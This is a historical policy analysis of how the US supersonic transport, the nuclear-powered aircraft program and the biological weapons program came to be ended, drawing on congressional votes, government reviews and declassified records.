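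In April 1970 Proxmire wrote to the members of the government review committee to ask whether they had learned anything in the past year that changed their views. All but DuBridge replied that their views were substantially the same. In March 1969 DuBridge had written that the government should not subsidize a device with "neither commercial attractiveness nor public acceptance". Now he wrote that the president had a broader view and that he shared the president's faith in American industry to solve the remaining problems. When Representative Sidney Yates pressed him, he said that he was a soldier and would support the president's decision. He did not cite any new finding about the airplane.

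Much of the material that reached the public came from the home office of William Shurcliff, a physicist in Massachusetts who founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in March 1967 with the Harvard biologist John Edsall. Shurcliff had no inside information. He ran the league on evenings and weekends, and used a homemade machine to address newsletters to its 4,000 members. He sent some 200 newspapers a steady supply of press releases, along with maps of the areas where regular flights would cause sonic booms. His handbook on the SST sold more than 100,000 copies, and he mailed thousands more to members of Congress, airline officials and others.

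The League also became a major funder of the Coalition Against the SST, which Moss organized in early 1970 with a first contribution from a wealthy schoolteacher. Working with aides to Senator J. William Fulbright, the Coalition persuaded 15 prominent economists to publish statements opposing the program. They included Milton Friedman and John Kenneth Galbraith, who agreed on little else in economic policy. The Coalition also targeted the support that the program drew from its contracts. The Department of Transportation had sent each member of Congress a map of the subcontracts his state could expect. George Eads, a Princeton economist, prepared a rival map showing that all but a few states would pay more in taxes than they received in contracts.

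### What changed in 1970

Senators could already have read most of the government's unfavorable findings when they voted 58 to 22 for the SST in December 1969. The papers that Reuss had obtained covered the sonic boom, the noise and the doubtful economics. The Department of Transportation had disputed the papers before the Senate Appropriations Committee that November, but the papers seem to have made almost no difference to the vote, which looked much like those of earlier years.

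The SST's backers help explain this. Warren Magnuson and Henry Jackson, the senators from Boeing's home state of Washington, chaired committees and subcommittees that handled billions of dollars for other senators' states. Proxmire and his allies had far fewer favors to trade. After Proxmire won 19 votes in 1967, Magnuson boasted that he could have had half of those votes if he had needed them.

This kind of influence works best on issues that few voters follow, and in 1970 many more voters began to follow the SST. In May the House approved the program's money by only 176 votes to 172, so both sides knew it could lose. That same month, Train gave the first damaging public testimony by an important member of the administration. Nationally known senators, including Democrat Edmund Muskie of Maine and Republican Charles Percy of Illinois, joined the opposition. Governor Nelson Rockefeller banned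 the SST from New York, one end of the busiest ocean route. Environmental groups raised the issue in that autumn's campaigns, and many senators who had voted for the airplane promised voters that they would oppose it.

An aide to Magnuson later said that Magnuson and Jackson had called every senator they thought they could influence and pressed them hard, but that such pressure fails once an issue has the whole country's attention. The aide had a motive to present the defeat as beyond anyone's control. Still, the votes fit his account, since Magnuson and Jackson held the same positions in both years yet lost the support of about ten senators or more.

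Some of those senators may not have expected to win. Proxmire had always lost by a wide margin, so a senator could promise to vote against the SST and assume that others would save it. If several reasoned this way, the December vote overstated how many wanted the program to end. But the Senate voted again in March, when everyone knew the program could lose, and a majority again refused the money.

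*The Supersonic Transport* also points to slower changes in opinion. Americans worried less about falling behind in technology than they had in 1963, and Vietnam had made them less trusting of official judgment. In the 1969 debate on ballistic missile defense, Congress had seriously challenged an administration over a major high-technology program for the first time. These changes probably made senators easier to persuade, but they cannot explain such a large swing from one December to the next.

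### The supporters' case

Supporters could fairly reply that Congress was being asked to pay for only two prototypes, which could not have harmed the stratosphere. Even Train had asked only that scientists understand the effects before any country began "a massive introduction" of supersonic airliners. Prototypes would also have replaced some of the guesses about noise, range and fuel with measurements. Edward David, who succeeded DuBridge as science adviser in September 1970, made a broader version of this argument after the Senate vote. In a statement that 34 prominent scientists and engineers also signed, he called the vote the wrong way to deal with new technology.

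The argument was weak because the program had already produced measurements, and officials had made little use of them. After the Oklahoma City tests, the FAA had chosen an airplane with a stronger boom. When John Shaffer, the FAA's new head, told Congress that sonic booms were "not destructive", the government had already paid $218,000 for damage in Oklahoma City.

Supporters also argued that other countries would build supersonic airliners anyway. Chatham and Huddle thought the real choice might be which country's SSTs would affect the world's environment. If so, an American halt would lose the sales without protecting the ozone. Henry Wallich, a Yale economist who advised the Treasury, thought there was a strong case for banning SSTs, but that the United States should proceed if Concorde proved viable. He also saw a case for delaying construction while development continued, which might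 lose the country part of the market but might also produce a better airplane at a lower cost. Of the 16 economists the Coalition contacted, he was the only one who did not favor ending federal support. His proposal was close to a pause, but none of the four Senate votes offered that option.

The administration estimated that going without an SST would cost the country $72 billion in its balance of payments through 1990, because airlines would buy foreign airplanes instead. Nixon's balance-of-payments panel had counted passengers' spending as well as airplane sales, and concluded that even a successful SST would send more dollars out of the country than it brought in. To sell enough SSTs, the industry needed many more people to fly abroad. The panel expected more of these new travelers to be Americans on foreign airlines than foreigners on American ones, and the Americans would also spend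 money at their destinations.

The argument about jobs was harder to answer. The economy was weak, the aerospace industry was in a slump and thousands of people worked on the program. The administration increasingly stressed employment as the debate went on, which led some observers to suspect that the SST had become an expensive form of welfare for the industry. Even so, the workers would lose their jobs if the program ended, while the dangers to the atmosphere were still uncertain.

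After the close House vote in May 1970, the White House defended the program by collecting letters of endorsement from government departments, which went to the Senate Appropriations Committee. William Magruder, who headed a new office for the SST in the Department of Transportation, told the senators there was no evidence that the plane was likely to cause significant harm to the environment. Industry and labor paid for advertisements, including one in March 1971 that wrongly announced that the Soviet Tu-144 was about to enter commercial service.

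### The last votes and the failed revival

Work continued after the December vote because the House still wanted to fund the airplane. As Bell describes, the two chambers compromised by funding the SST through March 1971 and agreeing to hold a separate vote on its future before the money ran out. The SST's supporters gained about three more months of funding but gave up the protection of a larger bill, which the collider's supporters sought for their own project in 1993.

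The program's supporters used the time before the March vote fairly well. They won five more Senate votes than in December, while opponents lost one. Some of the gain may have come from newly elected senators and better attendance, and some from lobbying. The Senate still voted against the program, and the House had also turned against it.

Two months later, supporters got $85.3 million for continued development into a supplemental appropriations bill, which adds money partway through the fiscal year. Voteview's *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 54* lists Proxmire as the sponsor of the amendment that removed the money, by 58 votes to 37. His margin grew from five votes in March to 21 in May, although the sum was less than a third of what the Senate had refused in December.

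By then the government could not have just resumed the program where it had stopped. According to *The Supersonic Transport*, a revived program would likely have needed new engines, probably of the quieter type that the FAA had rejected. Quieter engines would have answered one of the main objections to the airplane, but would have meant redesigning a part that the government had already paid General Electric to develop.

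### Evidence, with some help from the budget

Bell sent questionnaires to nearly 400 members of Congress who had taken part in the votes, paying particular attention to those who had changed sides. From their answers and from reports of the time, he concluded that neither the economic nor the environmental arguments could have defeated the airplane alone. This is plausible because the two kinds of argument depended on each other. Banning sonic booms over land weakened the economic case for the airplane, and quieter engines would have cost more. However, politicians explaining a vote some years later are likely to give their most respectable reasons, and some members presumably did not answer.

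*The Supersonic Transport* gives somewhat more weight to money. It concludes that Congress withdrew its support mainly because members had other priorities in a tight year, and that expert testimony on the airplane's poor prospects was decisive. The tight budget could well have decided the March vote, which would have gone the other way if three senators had changed sides, but it explains less about the May vote, when more senators refused a smaller sum. Much of what people called the economic case also didn't depend on the budget, since an airliner that could not compete with a 747 would have been a poor investment even in a year of surplus.

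Evidence was the stronger cause. The SST probably would not have ended when it did without the findings on its noise, sonic boom and commercial prospects, and the warnings about the stratosphere. Those findings had little effect while they circulated among officials, or even when Reuss first made them public. They began to change votes after Garwin, Train, Moss and others explained them in open hearings and voters started asking candidates about them. *The Supersonic Transport* argues that competent critics with a public hearing might have ended the program between 1964 and 1968. The results from Oklahoma City were available by then, but Proxmire won only 19 votes in 1967, which suggests that the critics were still far from having enough support.

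The president, his science advisers and the most powerful senators involved all wanted the airplane, so leadership from the top does not explain why the program ended. Time magazine gave much of the credit for the December vote to Proxmire's persistence. Without it, there might have been no amendment for senators to support when they changed their minds. But he had been trying to stop the SST since it began, and for most of that time he lost badly.

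## How a new administration ended the nuclear-powered aircraft

President Kennedy stopped the nuclear-powered aircraft within ten weeks of taking office, despite the program's strong support in Congress. This reversed the roles in the supersonic transport case, where Congress stopped a program that the president supported to the end. By the time Kennedy acted, the aircraft program had survived a cancellation in 1953, the loss of its main purpose in 1956 and at least 14 reviews. The reasons those earlier attempts to end it failed help explain why Kennedy's succeeded.

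### A reactor in place of a flame

A jet engine compresses air, heats it and expels it from the back. An ordinary engine heats the air by burning fuel, which limits the airplane's range. A nuclear-powered engine heats the air with a reactor, which uses so little uranium that fuel barely limits range. According to GAO's summary, the Air Force's 1955 requirement was for a bomber that could take off from deep inside the United States, reach any target in the world by a roundabout route and fly home.

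The difficulty was building a reactor that produced enough heat but was light enough to fly with its shielding. Without heavy shielding, the radiation would kill the crew, and reactors of the 1950s were already about as big as two stacked railroad cabooses, according to Waid's Air Force history, *History in Two*. A heavier airplane needs more thrust, which takes a hotter or larger reactor, and a larger reactor needs more shielding. A hotter reactor could provide more thrust without being larger, but few materials could survive jet-engine temperatures inside a reactor for long. Designers also tried to save weight by putting part of the shield around the reactor and part around the crew, but this let more radiation escape in directions away from the crew.

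In General Electric's design, called the direct cycle, air flowed straight through the reactor, where hot fuel elements heated it instead of a flame. The design was simple, but it leaked radioactivity. Herbert York, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, said in a briefing that one pass over a cow pasture at 5,000 to 10,000 feet would contaminate the milk beyond the safe limit, according to a secret letter from the Chief of Naval Operations to his admirals (U.S. Navy, 1959).

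Pratt & Whitney's indirect cycle kept the air out of the reactor. One loop of liquid metal carried heat from the core to an exchanger, and a second carried it to radiators inside the engine, which heated the air. A single closed shield could then surround the reactor, and York thought an airplane of the same weight would fly faster and higher. But by 1957 the company was at least a year behind General Electric, partly because it kept changing its reactor. It began with water at very high pressure, moved to a reactor whose fuel circulated as a liquid, tried using two of those, and went back to one. In October 1957 the AEC settled on solid fuel, after Pratt & Whitney and Oak Ridge National Laboratory had spent about $48 million on liquid fuel.

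The government funded both approaches. GAO put operating costs at $468 million for the direct cycle and $209 million for the indirect cycle.

The direct cycle worked on the ground. In January 1956 General Electric ran a turbojet on heat from a reactor alone, and Waid reports that a later version drove two engines for 64 hours without stopping. Convair, one of the airframe companies, flew a converted B-36 bomber with a small working reactor on board in a series of 47 test flights that ended in March 1957. Ordinary engines powered the airplane, and the reactor was there for experiments on shielding and radiation. Nobody had a reactor light and hot enough to make a better bomber than one that burned kerosene.

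### The cancellation that came undone

The Eisenhower administration first tried to stop the program in April 1953, about three months after taking office, when the National Security Council decided to eliminate it as unnecessary for national security. An Air Force scientific committee had just recommended cutting the program in half because progress did not justify the level of activity. According to Waid, Defense Secretary Charles Wilson thought an experimental flight was worthless unless the airplane was the prototype of a weapon.

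The Pentagon struck out the program's new funds but let the Air Force continue it with money Congress had granted in earlier years. The Air Force planned to spend about $9.6 million in fiscal 1954. Nobody withdrew the requirement the Joint Chiefs of Staff had set in 1951, when they declared that the armed forces needed a nuclear power plant for aircraft. In May 1953 the chairman of the committee that linked the services with the AEC told Congress that this requirement was still valid, since the administration had disapproved only particular projects. By December the Air Force had told the AEC that an intercontinental bomber had the highest priority and that a nuclear one might be ready by 1960. A year later the Air Force and the AEC were again asking General Electric for a weapon.

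Wilson's condition may have added to the program's problems. To meet it, the Air Force asked for a bomber that would cruise on nuclear heat, then burn ordinary fuel for a supersonic dash over the target. The first ones were to be in service in 1963. This was much harder than flying a slow test airplane. The available materials could not deliver the required performance, so the bomber's predicted weight rose and its predicted dash became shorter. In December 1956, after officials had met with the president, the administration canceled the bomber but kept both engines in development.

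GAO counts eight successive objectives in nine years.

| Period | What the program was meant to produce |
|---|---|
| April 1952 to May 1953 | A test flight on nuclear power in late 1956 |
| May 1953 to November 1954 | Reactor research and components, with no date for a flight |
| November 1954 to December 1956 | A bomber with a supersonic dash |
| January to March 1957 | An engine, with no plan to fly it |
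| April 1957 to February 1958 | An engine, with a first flight in 1963 or 1964 |
| March to October 1958 | An engine for a militarily useful airplane |
| October 1958 to July 1959 | A bomber that would stay in the air, launch missiles and attack at low level |
| July 1959 to March 1961 | Better reactors, with flight plans deferred |

An objective lasted about 13 months on average, and replacing one took much of that time. After the bomber's cancellation, General Electric and the government took about seven months to agree in writing on what the company should do. The AEC's general manager blamed the delay on the company, which was holding out for a broader program than the government wanted.

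Construction could not keep up with the changes. GAO found about $17 million worth of facilities that the program had never, or hardly ever, used for their intended purpose. The most expensive was an $8 million test complex in Idaho with a hangar for the airplane. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle*, a shielded locomotive would tow the airplane inside on a four-rail track, and the crew would leave through a hatch shielded with lead bricks and walk through tunnels to shower and change. Builders finished the complex in July 1959, seven months after the AEC's commissioners had decided that no nuclear airplane could fly from the site because a crash might release radioactive material. The building could still have been used for ground tests, but by late 1962 it had been used only for storage.

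### Why 14 reviews did not stop it

At least 14 groups examined the program between April 1955 and July 1960, and several found that the current plan could not work. In April 1957 a Pentagon-appointed group complained of needless duplication and "lack of firm decision and direction", but it also thought that unlimited range justified a substantial research program. In May a board of officers concluded that nobody could build an airplane to meet the 1955 requirement with existing technology. A panel of generals agreed in June and recommended a more realistic requirement. In February 1958 another panel recommended more work on the reactor and advised against rushing to fly.

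Each of these groups rejected a plan or a timetable and recommended something more modest. The program's managers could usually follow that advice without ending the program. According to GAO, the groups' general task was to evaluate results and advise on direction, which did not require them to consider whether the work should continue. The Air Force, the program's main sponsor, had also set up half of the groups.

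Most of the reviewers knew the program only slightly. One group assigned to assess the whole program in 1957 spent a day with each of four contractors and five days in meetings in Washington. GAO could check the membership of five groups, and only one of the 28 members served on more than one group. Few of them could have compared a contractor's promises with those it had made the year before. An Air Force panel complained in July 1959 that the field was too complicated for such brief contacts to do any good, and asked for a permanent board instead.

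### What the two sides disputed in 1959

The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 gave supporters of the airplane a new argument. That month a subcommittee of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, appealed directly to Eisenhower to support the program. By December the Air Force was proposing to put General Electric's engine in a tanker-type jet, and the Navy wanted to put a nuclear propeller engine in the Princess, a British flying boat. A 1958 report of a Soviet nuclear bomber added to the pressure. Eisenhower told Congress early that year that he saw no urgency, but he let work on both engines continue.

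According to Idaho National Laboratory, the members of the Joint Committee wanted the first airplane to be a slow showpiece whose only function was to fly before a Soviet one did. They did not expect it to be fit for combat. York thought this ambition had distorted the whole program. He wrote in July 1959 that the program had spent most of its $900 million looking for short cuts to early flight and very little on a high-performance reactor. He thought it was still at least four years away from an airplane that could "just barely fly".

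York estimated that a direct-cycle airplane using the only reactor material that would be ready soon could not do much better than 0.56 times the speed of sound at 10,000 feet. The Air Force's jet bombers already flew faster and higher on ordinary fuel. He thought the indirect cycle might reach 0.86 times the speed of sound and 25,000 feet, but that engine was further from ready.

Major General Donald Keirn, who ran the program for both the Air Force and the AEC, answered York the next day. He said a different fuel could bring the airplane up to 0.9 times the speed of sound. He conceded it might not yet be a desirable or essential part of a weapon system, but insisted that it had military potential. The Air Force wanted two aircraft, at a cost of $940.5 million between 1960 and 1964, with a first flight early in 1964. To protect people on the ground, the test airplane would travel to and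 from the test area on ordinary fuel. It would therefore weigh 585,000 pounds, including 180,000 pounds of fuel.

After hearing both men, the Joint Chiefs said they were not convinced of a military requirement for such a weapon, but that there was a military requirement to continue development. The Chief of Naval Operations, who had his own interests to protect, called this "a fine point" in a letter mostly about keeping control of the Navy's Polaris missile submarines. The distinction was a large part of why the program continued, because a requirement to continue development, unlike a requirement for a weapon, set no task that engineers could show the airplane was unable to perform.

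The AEC was unhappy with the arrangement too. Its scientific advisers had judged in May 1959 that General Electric's reactor was ready to fly an experimental airplane, and then the Pentagon announced that this reactor did not meet its needs. The AEC's chairman asked for specific requirements, which the Pentagon did not clarify until February 1960. The plan then was to take one engine to the flight stage in the mid-1960s, but to keep developing both until progress or the lack of it made a choice possible. The Joint Committee had complained in 1959 that the yearly spending was a holding operation to avoid difficult decisions. The committee wanted a decision to fly and York wanted a better reactor, but both had good reason to object to what the government was doing.

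### January to March 1961

Eisenhower's last budget had left open which engine would survive, and people in the program expected Kennedy to choose. General Electric could probably fly first, but Pratt & Whitney's design promised the better airplane. Choosing between them would have meant deciding what the airplane was for. That January, the head of General Electric's nuclear aircraft department told engineers in Cincinnati that the only question left was when, and that the engine would be ready as soon as an airframe was.

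Kennedy (1961) dealt with the program in one paragraph of his *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget* on 28 March. He wrote that the possibility of a militarily useful aircraft in the foreseeable future was "still very remote". Ending work on both engines and the airframe would save $35 million in fiscal 1962, on top of Eisenhower's cuts, and avoid the $1 billion or more that a first flight would still cost.

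General Electric disputed both of his main claims, that useful nuclear flight was remote and that a first flight would cost that much, according to a news report of 1 April 1961 quoted in LA Daily Mirror's *Kennedy Kills Project to Build Atomic Airplane* (2011). Supporters of the program said that it needed less than $200 million more and that an aircraft could fly in 1963.

The Air Force's 1959 plan suggests that Kennedy's estimate was much closer than the supporters'. The plan would have cost $940.5 million, and total spending on the program had risen by only about $140 million in the two years since York gave his figure of $900 million, so most of the plan's cost was still to come. The supporters may have had a cruder airplane in mind, with less testing. The two sides differed little on timing, since York's "at least four years" in mid-1959 also pointed to 1963, and mainly disagreed about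 whether such a flight was worth having.

The Kennedy administration sent termination notices to General Electric, Pratt & Whitney and Convair in March, before Congress had voted on the new budget, so anyone who wanted to save the program would soon have had to rebuild it. Time's *Grounded by the Budget* reported "howls of consternation" from several manufacturers. Idahoans sent a flood of telegrams to Senator Henry Dworshak, and Governor Robert Smylie warned the president that losing the program's 500 jobs in Idaho would be a disaster for the state. Kennedy had expected such protests. He said in his message that special interests resist every attempt to remove unjustified items from the defense budget, and that critics always prefer savings that fall on someone else's plant or community.

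### The research that continued

Kennedy moved the materials and reactor research to the AEC's budget, where he said it belonged "as a non-defense research item". The AEC no longer had to produce results that could be used in an airplane.

Much of this work went toward reactors for spacecraft. The AEC assigned the unused Idaho complex to SNAP-50, a project that needed a building for an experimental reactor cooled by liquid lithium. Pratt & Whitney intended to use one of its Connecticut laboratories for the same project. The AEC told GAO that the aircraft program's work on materials and shielding had undoubtedly been of great value to the space effort, but that nobody could calculate how much time or money it had saved. The AEC had a strong incentive to say this because it had just spent $508 million on an airplane that never flew, but the reuse of the buildings gives the claim some support.

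According to GAO, the office in charge of the airplane was already running projects on nuclear rockets and ramjets before the cancellation, though Waid writes as if the AEC took them up afterward. In August 1960 that office handed the rockets over to a new office that the AEC shared with NASA. The rocket and ramjet projects ran alongside the airplane program and would probably have continued without its research. Some of what the program left behind had no use. The AEC still held more than 15,000 pounds of yttrium oxide that it had paid to purify, and the Commerce Department advised in 1962 that it was a bad time to sell.

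### Why the decision held

Kennedy was raising the defense budget when he ended the program, so a shortage of money does not explain the decision. An early 1961 review, published in the State Department's historical records, proposed adding $433 million for research, development and testing alone. The $35 million that Kennedy saved on the airplane was less than 1 percent of what Eisenhower had requested for such work. Kennedy also wrote that the country's arms must be adequate "without being bound by arbitrary budget ceilings". Eisenhower had kept half of the program even though he was balancing the budget. In his *Annual Budget Message to the Congress* (1961), he pointed to a surplus the year before and a narrowly balanced budget to come. Kennedy did care what the airplane would cost, but he would probably have ended the program even with more money to spend.

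Evidence contributed to the cancellation. York found in 1959 that the first airplane would be inferior to existing bombers, and the Joint Chiefs had declined to say that they needed it. About a year before the program was canceled, the Pentagon also replaced the temporary panels with a standing review group of people who had followed the program for years. The deputy secretary of defense later told GAO that this group's reports "played an important part" in the cancellation. He was responding to criticism of the Pentagon's management and had an interest in showing that it had improved, but a standing group could at least remember what the contractors had said before.

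Missiles probably mattered as much to the cancellation as the airplane's own problems. When the Air Force revived the program at the end of 1953, it could argue that the country urgently needed a bomber with intercontinental range. By 1961, missiles were a substitute. In the message that ended the airplane, Kennedy also asked for 10 more Polaris submarines, for a total of 29, and for twice the capacity to produce Minuteman missiles. He did not mention missiles in his paragraph on the nuclear aircraft, but he had just used them to explain why he was cutting back the B-70, and the argument applied more strongly to a slower bomber that had not been built.

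Leadership also mattered because it determined when the program ended. Eisenhower's officials had York's findings for a year and a half and never ended the program. Without a change of president, work on one of the two engines would probably have continued for at least another year.

A new president had not been enough to end the program in 1953. Eisenhower's administration was just as new as Kennedy's and had equally poor reports of the program's progress, but it left the military requirement in force, the contractors at work and the Air Force with money to spend, and the bomber was revived within two years. Kennedy ended the contracts for the engines and the airframe, and gave the remaining research to an agency that had no use for a bomber. To revive the airplane, the Air Force would have had to ask for a new program when missiles could already do most of the bomber's job.

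## How Nixon came to renounce biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program after a single review, whereas the nuclear-powered aircraft program had continued through at least 14. The review began on 28 May 1969, and Nixon announced the result on 25 November. Unlike most of the aircraft's reviewers, his officials had to say what the weapons were for and set out the alternatives to having them. The request also came from the defense secretary, Melvin Laird, whose department owned the weapons.

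### What the weapons were for

The Army ran the program, with its main laboratories at Fort Detrick, Maryland, and a production plant at Pine Bluff Arsenal, Arkansas. It stockpiled disease agents that could kill people, temporarily sicken them or destroy crops.

The main purpose of US biological weapons was deterrence. If the Soviet Union believed the United States could answer a biological attack in kind, it would have less reason to launch one. Mauroni (2014), in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, adds that chemical and biological weapons offered a step between conventional and nuclear war. He directed an Air Force center on unconventional weapons and thinks people underrate these arguments, so his comments are a useful check on the official case for giving up the weapons.

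Officials had never worked out when they would use biological weapons. In October 1969 the staff of the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and defense policy, found "no comprehensive or coherent national policy". The United States had renounced the first use of lethal biological weapons. It had kept the option of using nonlethal ones first, if the president agreed, but the staff called policy on these "uncertain and undefined".

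### Scandals over a different weapon

On 30 April 1969, Laird wrote to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that he was increasingly concerned about the chemical and biological programs and the government's "public posture" on them. He asked for an immediate review.

Most of the bad publicity concerned chemical weapons. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah after a test of nerve agent. The military had dumped old chemical munitions at sea, and American forces in Vietnam were using tear gas and herbicides. In July 1969 a leak exposed soldiers on Okinawa to nerve agent. Mauroni calls the reasons for the review "largely political, not pragmatic", and lists Vietnam, Dugway, Okinawa and efforts at the United Nations to outlaw such weapons. The Okinawa leak came too late to have prompted the review, but it increased the pressure during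 it.

Kissinger's advice to Nixon supports Mauroni's view of the motive. Kissinger recommended a study because of uncertainty about policy and "increasing public concern", according to a note in the State Department's edition of his order for the study, *National Security Study Memorandum 59* (1969). He told officials to examine the threat, the usefulness of the weapons, the aims of research, costs, public relations and the American position on arms control, and to report by 5 September.

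Congress also made the chemical and biological weapons programs harder to run, though it ended neither. Senator Thomas McIntyre, the New Hampshire Democrat who later turned against the supersonic transport, sponsored an amendment to the defense bill that restricted the shipment and open-air testing of lethal agents. It also cut off money for delivery systems designed specifically for chemical or biological agents and required reports to Congress twice a year. Laird's staff helped redraft the amendment, and he endorsed it on 9 August. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *Annual Review of United States Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970) records that the restrictions became law on 19 November.

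In a statement on 9 August, Laird argued that the United States needed its own chemical weapons because, in the twentieth century, armies had used lethal chemicals only against enemies who could not immediately deter them or retaliate. He did not make the same argument for biological weapons. He said their value as a deterrent was less clear because nobody could be sure of identifying a biological attacker. Instead, he defended a "biological research program" that would develop vaccines and treatments and guard against technological surprise.

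That summer Laird also told his staff to stop using the abbreviation CBW, for chemical and biological warfare, because it lumped together two separate programs. The State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a list of the review's documents, summarizes the meeting where he did so. Laird now called the chemical program a deterrent and the biological program research. This roughly matched the outcome of the review, which ended three months later.

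### Laird's pause

On 15 August, six days after his statement, Laird ordered production of biological agents to stop until the review was over. The National Security Council staff confirmed in October that replenishment of the stocks had stopped "pending the outcome" of the study. This was the clearest example of a true pause in the four cases.

The pause was cheap and simple to impose. Biological agents decay, so the Army had to replace some of its stock every year. Replacing one of the crop agents cost about $800,000. Laird could pause these replacements on his own authority, and his order left the production plant in place.

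However, because the agents decayed, the stockpile weakened during the pause. Delay in Washington therefore now worked against the program, whereas deadlock in Congress usually helps a program that is already running. The Defense Department was late with its contribution to the study, and Kissinger had to extend the deadline to 5 October. That delay would not have hurt the program if production had still been running.

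The pause lasted just over three months before it became permanent. It would have been harder to maintain if the study had taken years or if Laird had wanted to keep the weapons. His condition for resuming production was also easy to meet, because officials only had to finish a study, not show that the program was safe or useful.

### Two answers from the Pentagon

By October the Pentagon had produced two contradictory answers. Laird's office recommended research for defense only. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, sent Laird a paper on 17 October that called for vigorous research to maintain both offensive and defensive capabilities. The Chiefs also opposed any declaration that the United States would not use such weapons first.

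The president's scientific advisers sided with Laird's office. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler 2001) summarizes a letter that Lee DuBridge, the science adviser, sent Kissinger on 22 October. DuBridge agreed with a study the President's Science Advisory Committee had finished that summer, which recommended renouncing offensive biological warfare, buying nothing more for it and destroying the stocks. He wanted Nixon to publicize any such decision widely, because years of inconsistent policy had left the public skeptical.

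On 30 October, Kissinger took the draft report, which covered 11 issues, to a review group of senior officials. He had the issues regrouped under biological weapons, chemical weapons, and how tear gas and herbicides fitted with the Geneva Protocol, a 1925 treaty against using chemical or biological weapons in war. The United States had signed the protocol but never ratified it. Kissinger may have regrouped the issues only for convenience, but the Chiefs now had to defend biological weapons separately from chemical ones.

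His staff had reduced the biological question to four choices.

| What to keep | The staff's assessment | Who supported it |
|---|---|---|
| A full capability, including lethal weapons | Unacceptable political costs and no military advantage to offset them | Possibly the Joint Chiefs |
| Only weapons that make people ill | High political costs; some possible use in striking first at a weak enemy | Possibly the Joint Chiefs |
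| Research for offense and defense | High political costs and doubtful offensive value | Possibly the Joint Chiefs |
| Research for defense only | Enough, because the threat did not require usable weapons | Every agency except the Joint Chiefs |

Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, who spoke for the Chiefs at the meeting, confirmed that they favored a full capability. When Kissinger asked for an example of first use, Vannoy described an attack on an island, where American forces might want to make people ill without killing them. He acknowledged that some would die, possibly children and the elderly. He also argued that if a treaty limited nuclear weapons, the United States might face a strong Soviet biological capability that it could not match.

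Kissinger asked whether everyone else opposed the Chiefs. Ronald Spiers, the State Department official in charge of the draft, replied that his department would recommend opposing them, though Secretary of State William Rogers had not yet considered the matter. On 10 November, Spiers's committee submitted its revised report, *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (Interdepartmental Political-Military Group, 1969). A week later, Spiers advised Rogers to support Laird's position.

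Nixon met the full National Security Council on 18 November. According to the State Department's summary, the meeting focused on chemical warfare, which suggests that the question of biological weapons was close to settled.

### Why the Joint Chiefs gave way

The Chiefs had little to lose, since Vannoy told the review group that the United States had no militarily significant quantities of lethal biological weapons. They were defending a future option more than a force they expected to use.

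The program also had a weak constituency. Its research cost around $20 million a year, less than a tenth of the funding the Senate denied the supersonic transport in December 1970. Some of the money went to universities and companies, but the budget could not have supported a network of contractors nearly as large as the airliner's.

The Army had the most to lose, but it was largely shut out of the talks. The National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969) lists nobody from the Army Staff as present on 30 October. Warren Nutter, an assistant secretary, represented Laird's department, and Vannoy and a colonel represented the Chiefs. The Army was still represented indirectly, because its chief of staff was one of the Joint Chiefs. But Laird had told Nutter that summer to consult him while the department was drafting its papers, which gave Laird more influence over them than the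 Army had.

The Chiefs also struggled to explain what biological weapons would add to nuclear ones. Spiers said he could imagine using biological weapons first, almost as a strategic weapon, but that the United States would probably be using nuclear weapons too. Kissinger asked why it would need both. Vannoy replied that it would depend on how much destruction the United States wanted.

Mauroni considers the nuclear argument popular but insufficient, because a country without biological weapons might have to choose between escalating to nuclear war and not responding in kind. The objection is fair with respect to deterrence, but it assumes that biological retaliation would work. Kissinger's staff thought it would come too late to matter, because the United States would first have to detect the attack and then wait for its own weapons to infect anyone. Giving up biological weapons would therefore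 have removed a poor response to a biological attack, even if nuclear weapons were not always a credible replacement.

### Why chemical weapons survived

The United States kept its chemical weapons after the same review. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which carried Nixon's orders, set the program's goal as deterring other countries from using chemical weapons and retaliating if deterrence failed. Wampler mistakenly writes in the introduction to the documents that Nixon also ended the offensive chemical program.

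Nixon also placed limits on chemical weapons. He extended the no-first-use pledge to incapacitating chemicals and promised to submit the Geneva Protocol to the Senate. But he exempted tear gas and herbicides, which US forces were using in Vietnam, and allowed chemical stockpiles to remain overseas, except on Okinawa.

Officials could describe a battlefield use for chemical weapons. They act quickly, and an army that expects them has to fight in masks and heavy protective clothing. If the Soviet Union used them in Europe, responding in kind would impose the same handicap on Soviet troops. The Soviet Union was also known to have a chemical capability in Europe, which the staff thought surpassed the American one.

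Opponents of chemical weapons argued that nuclear weapons could deter a chemical attack too, and might do so more credibly if the United States had no chemical weapons, but that argument failed. Having a substitute therefore cannot fully explain why the United States gave up biological weapons. The military also had to value them little enough to accept the substitute.

Even for chemical weapons, the Chiefs did not get all they wanted. They alone had favored preparing to retaliate against the largest possible chemical attack, which would have cost at least $2 billion to $3 billion. Laird's office thought a smaller stockpile would be enough. It also proposed pausing production of chemical weapons until a type that was safer to store and handle was ready.

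So Nixon kept the weapons behind most of the scandals and gave up biological weapons, which had caused less trouble. This choice was easier for the military to accept and still gave him a striking announcement.

### The category Nixon left out

Toxins are poisons that living organisms produce. They do not reproduce or spread from person to person, so they act more like chemical weapons than like diseases. Nixon's November order did not mention them. He had banned biological weapons but kept chemical ones, so the military could keep toxins only if they were classified as chemical weapons.

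Scientists in the weapons program began moving their proposals into the omitted category. The New York Times also reported that agencies disagreed about how to classify toxins. Mauroni notes that at one meeting a Navy captain from the State Department had to explain to Kissinger what a toxin was.

At first, Nixon's advisers leaned toward treating toxins as chemicals. Michael Guhin of Kissinger's staff recommended this on 18 December, and proposed deciding the toxins' future by how useful they were as chemical weapons. DuBridge agreed with the definition, because he thought a biological agent had to be able to replicate. The distinction was scientifically reasonable but worked badly as a rule for ending a weapons program, because the United States could make toxins only by biological means, as Laird's deputy, David Packard, explained in February 1970. The military would have had to go on growing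 organisms to make weapons just after the president had renounced biological warfare, and other countries could hardly have been expected to see the difference.

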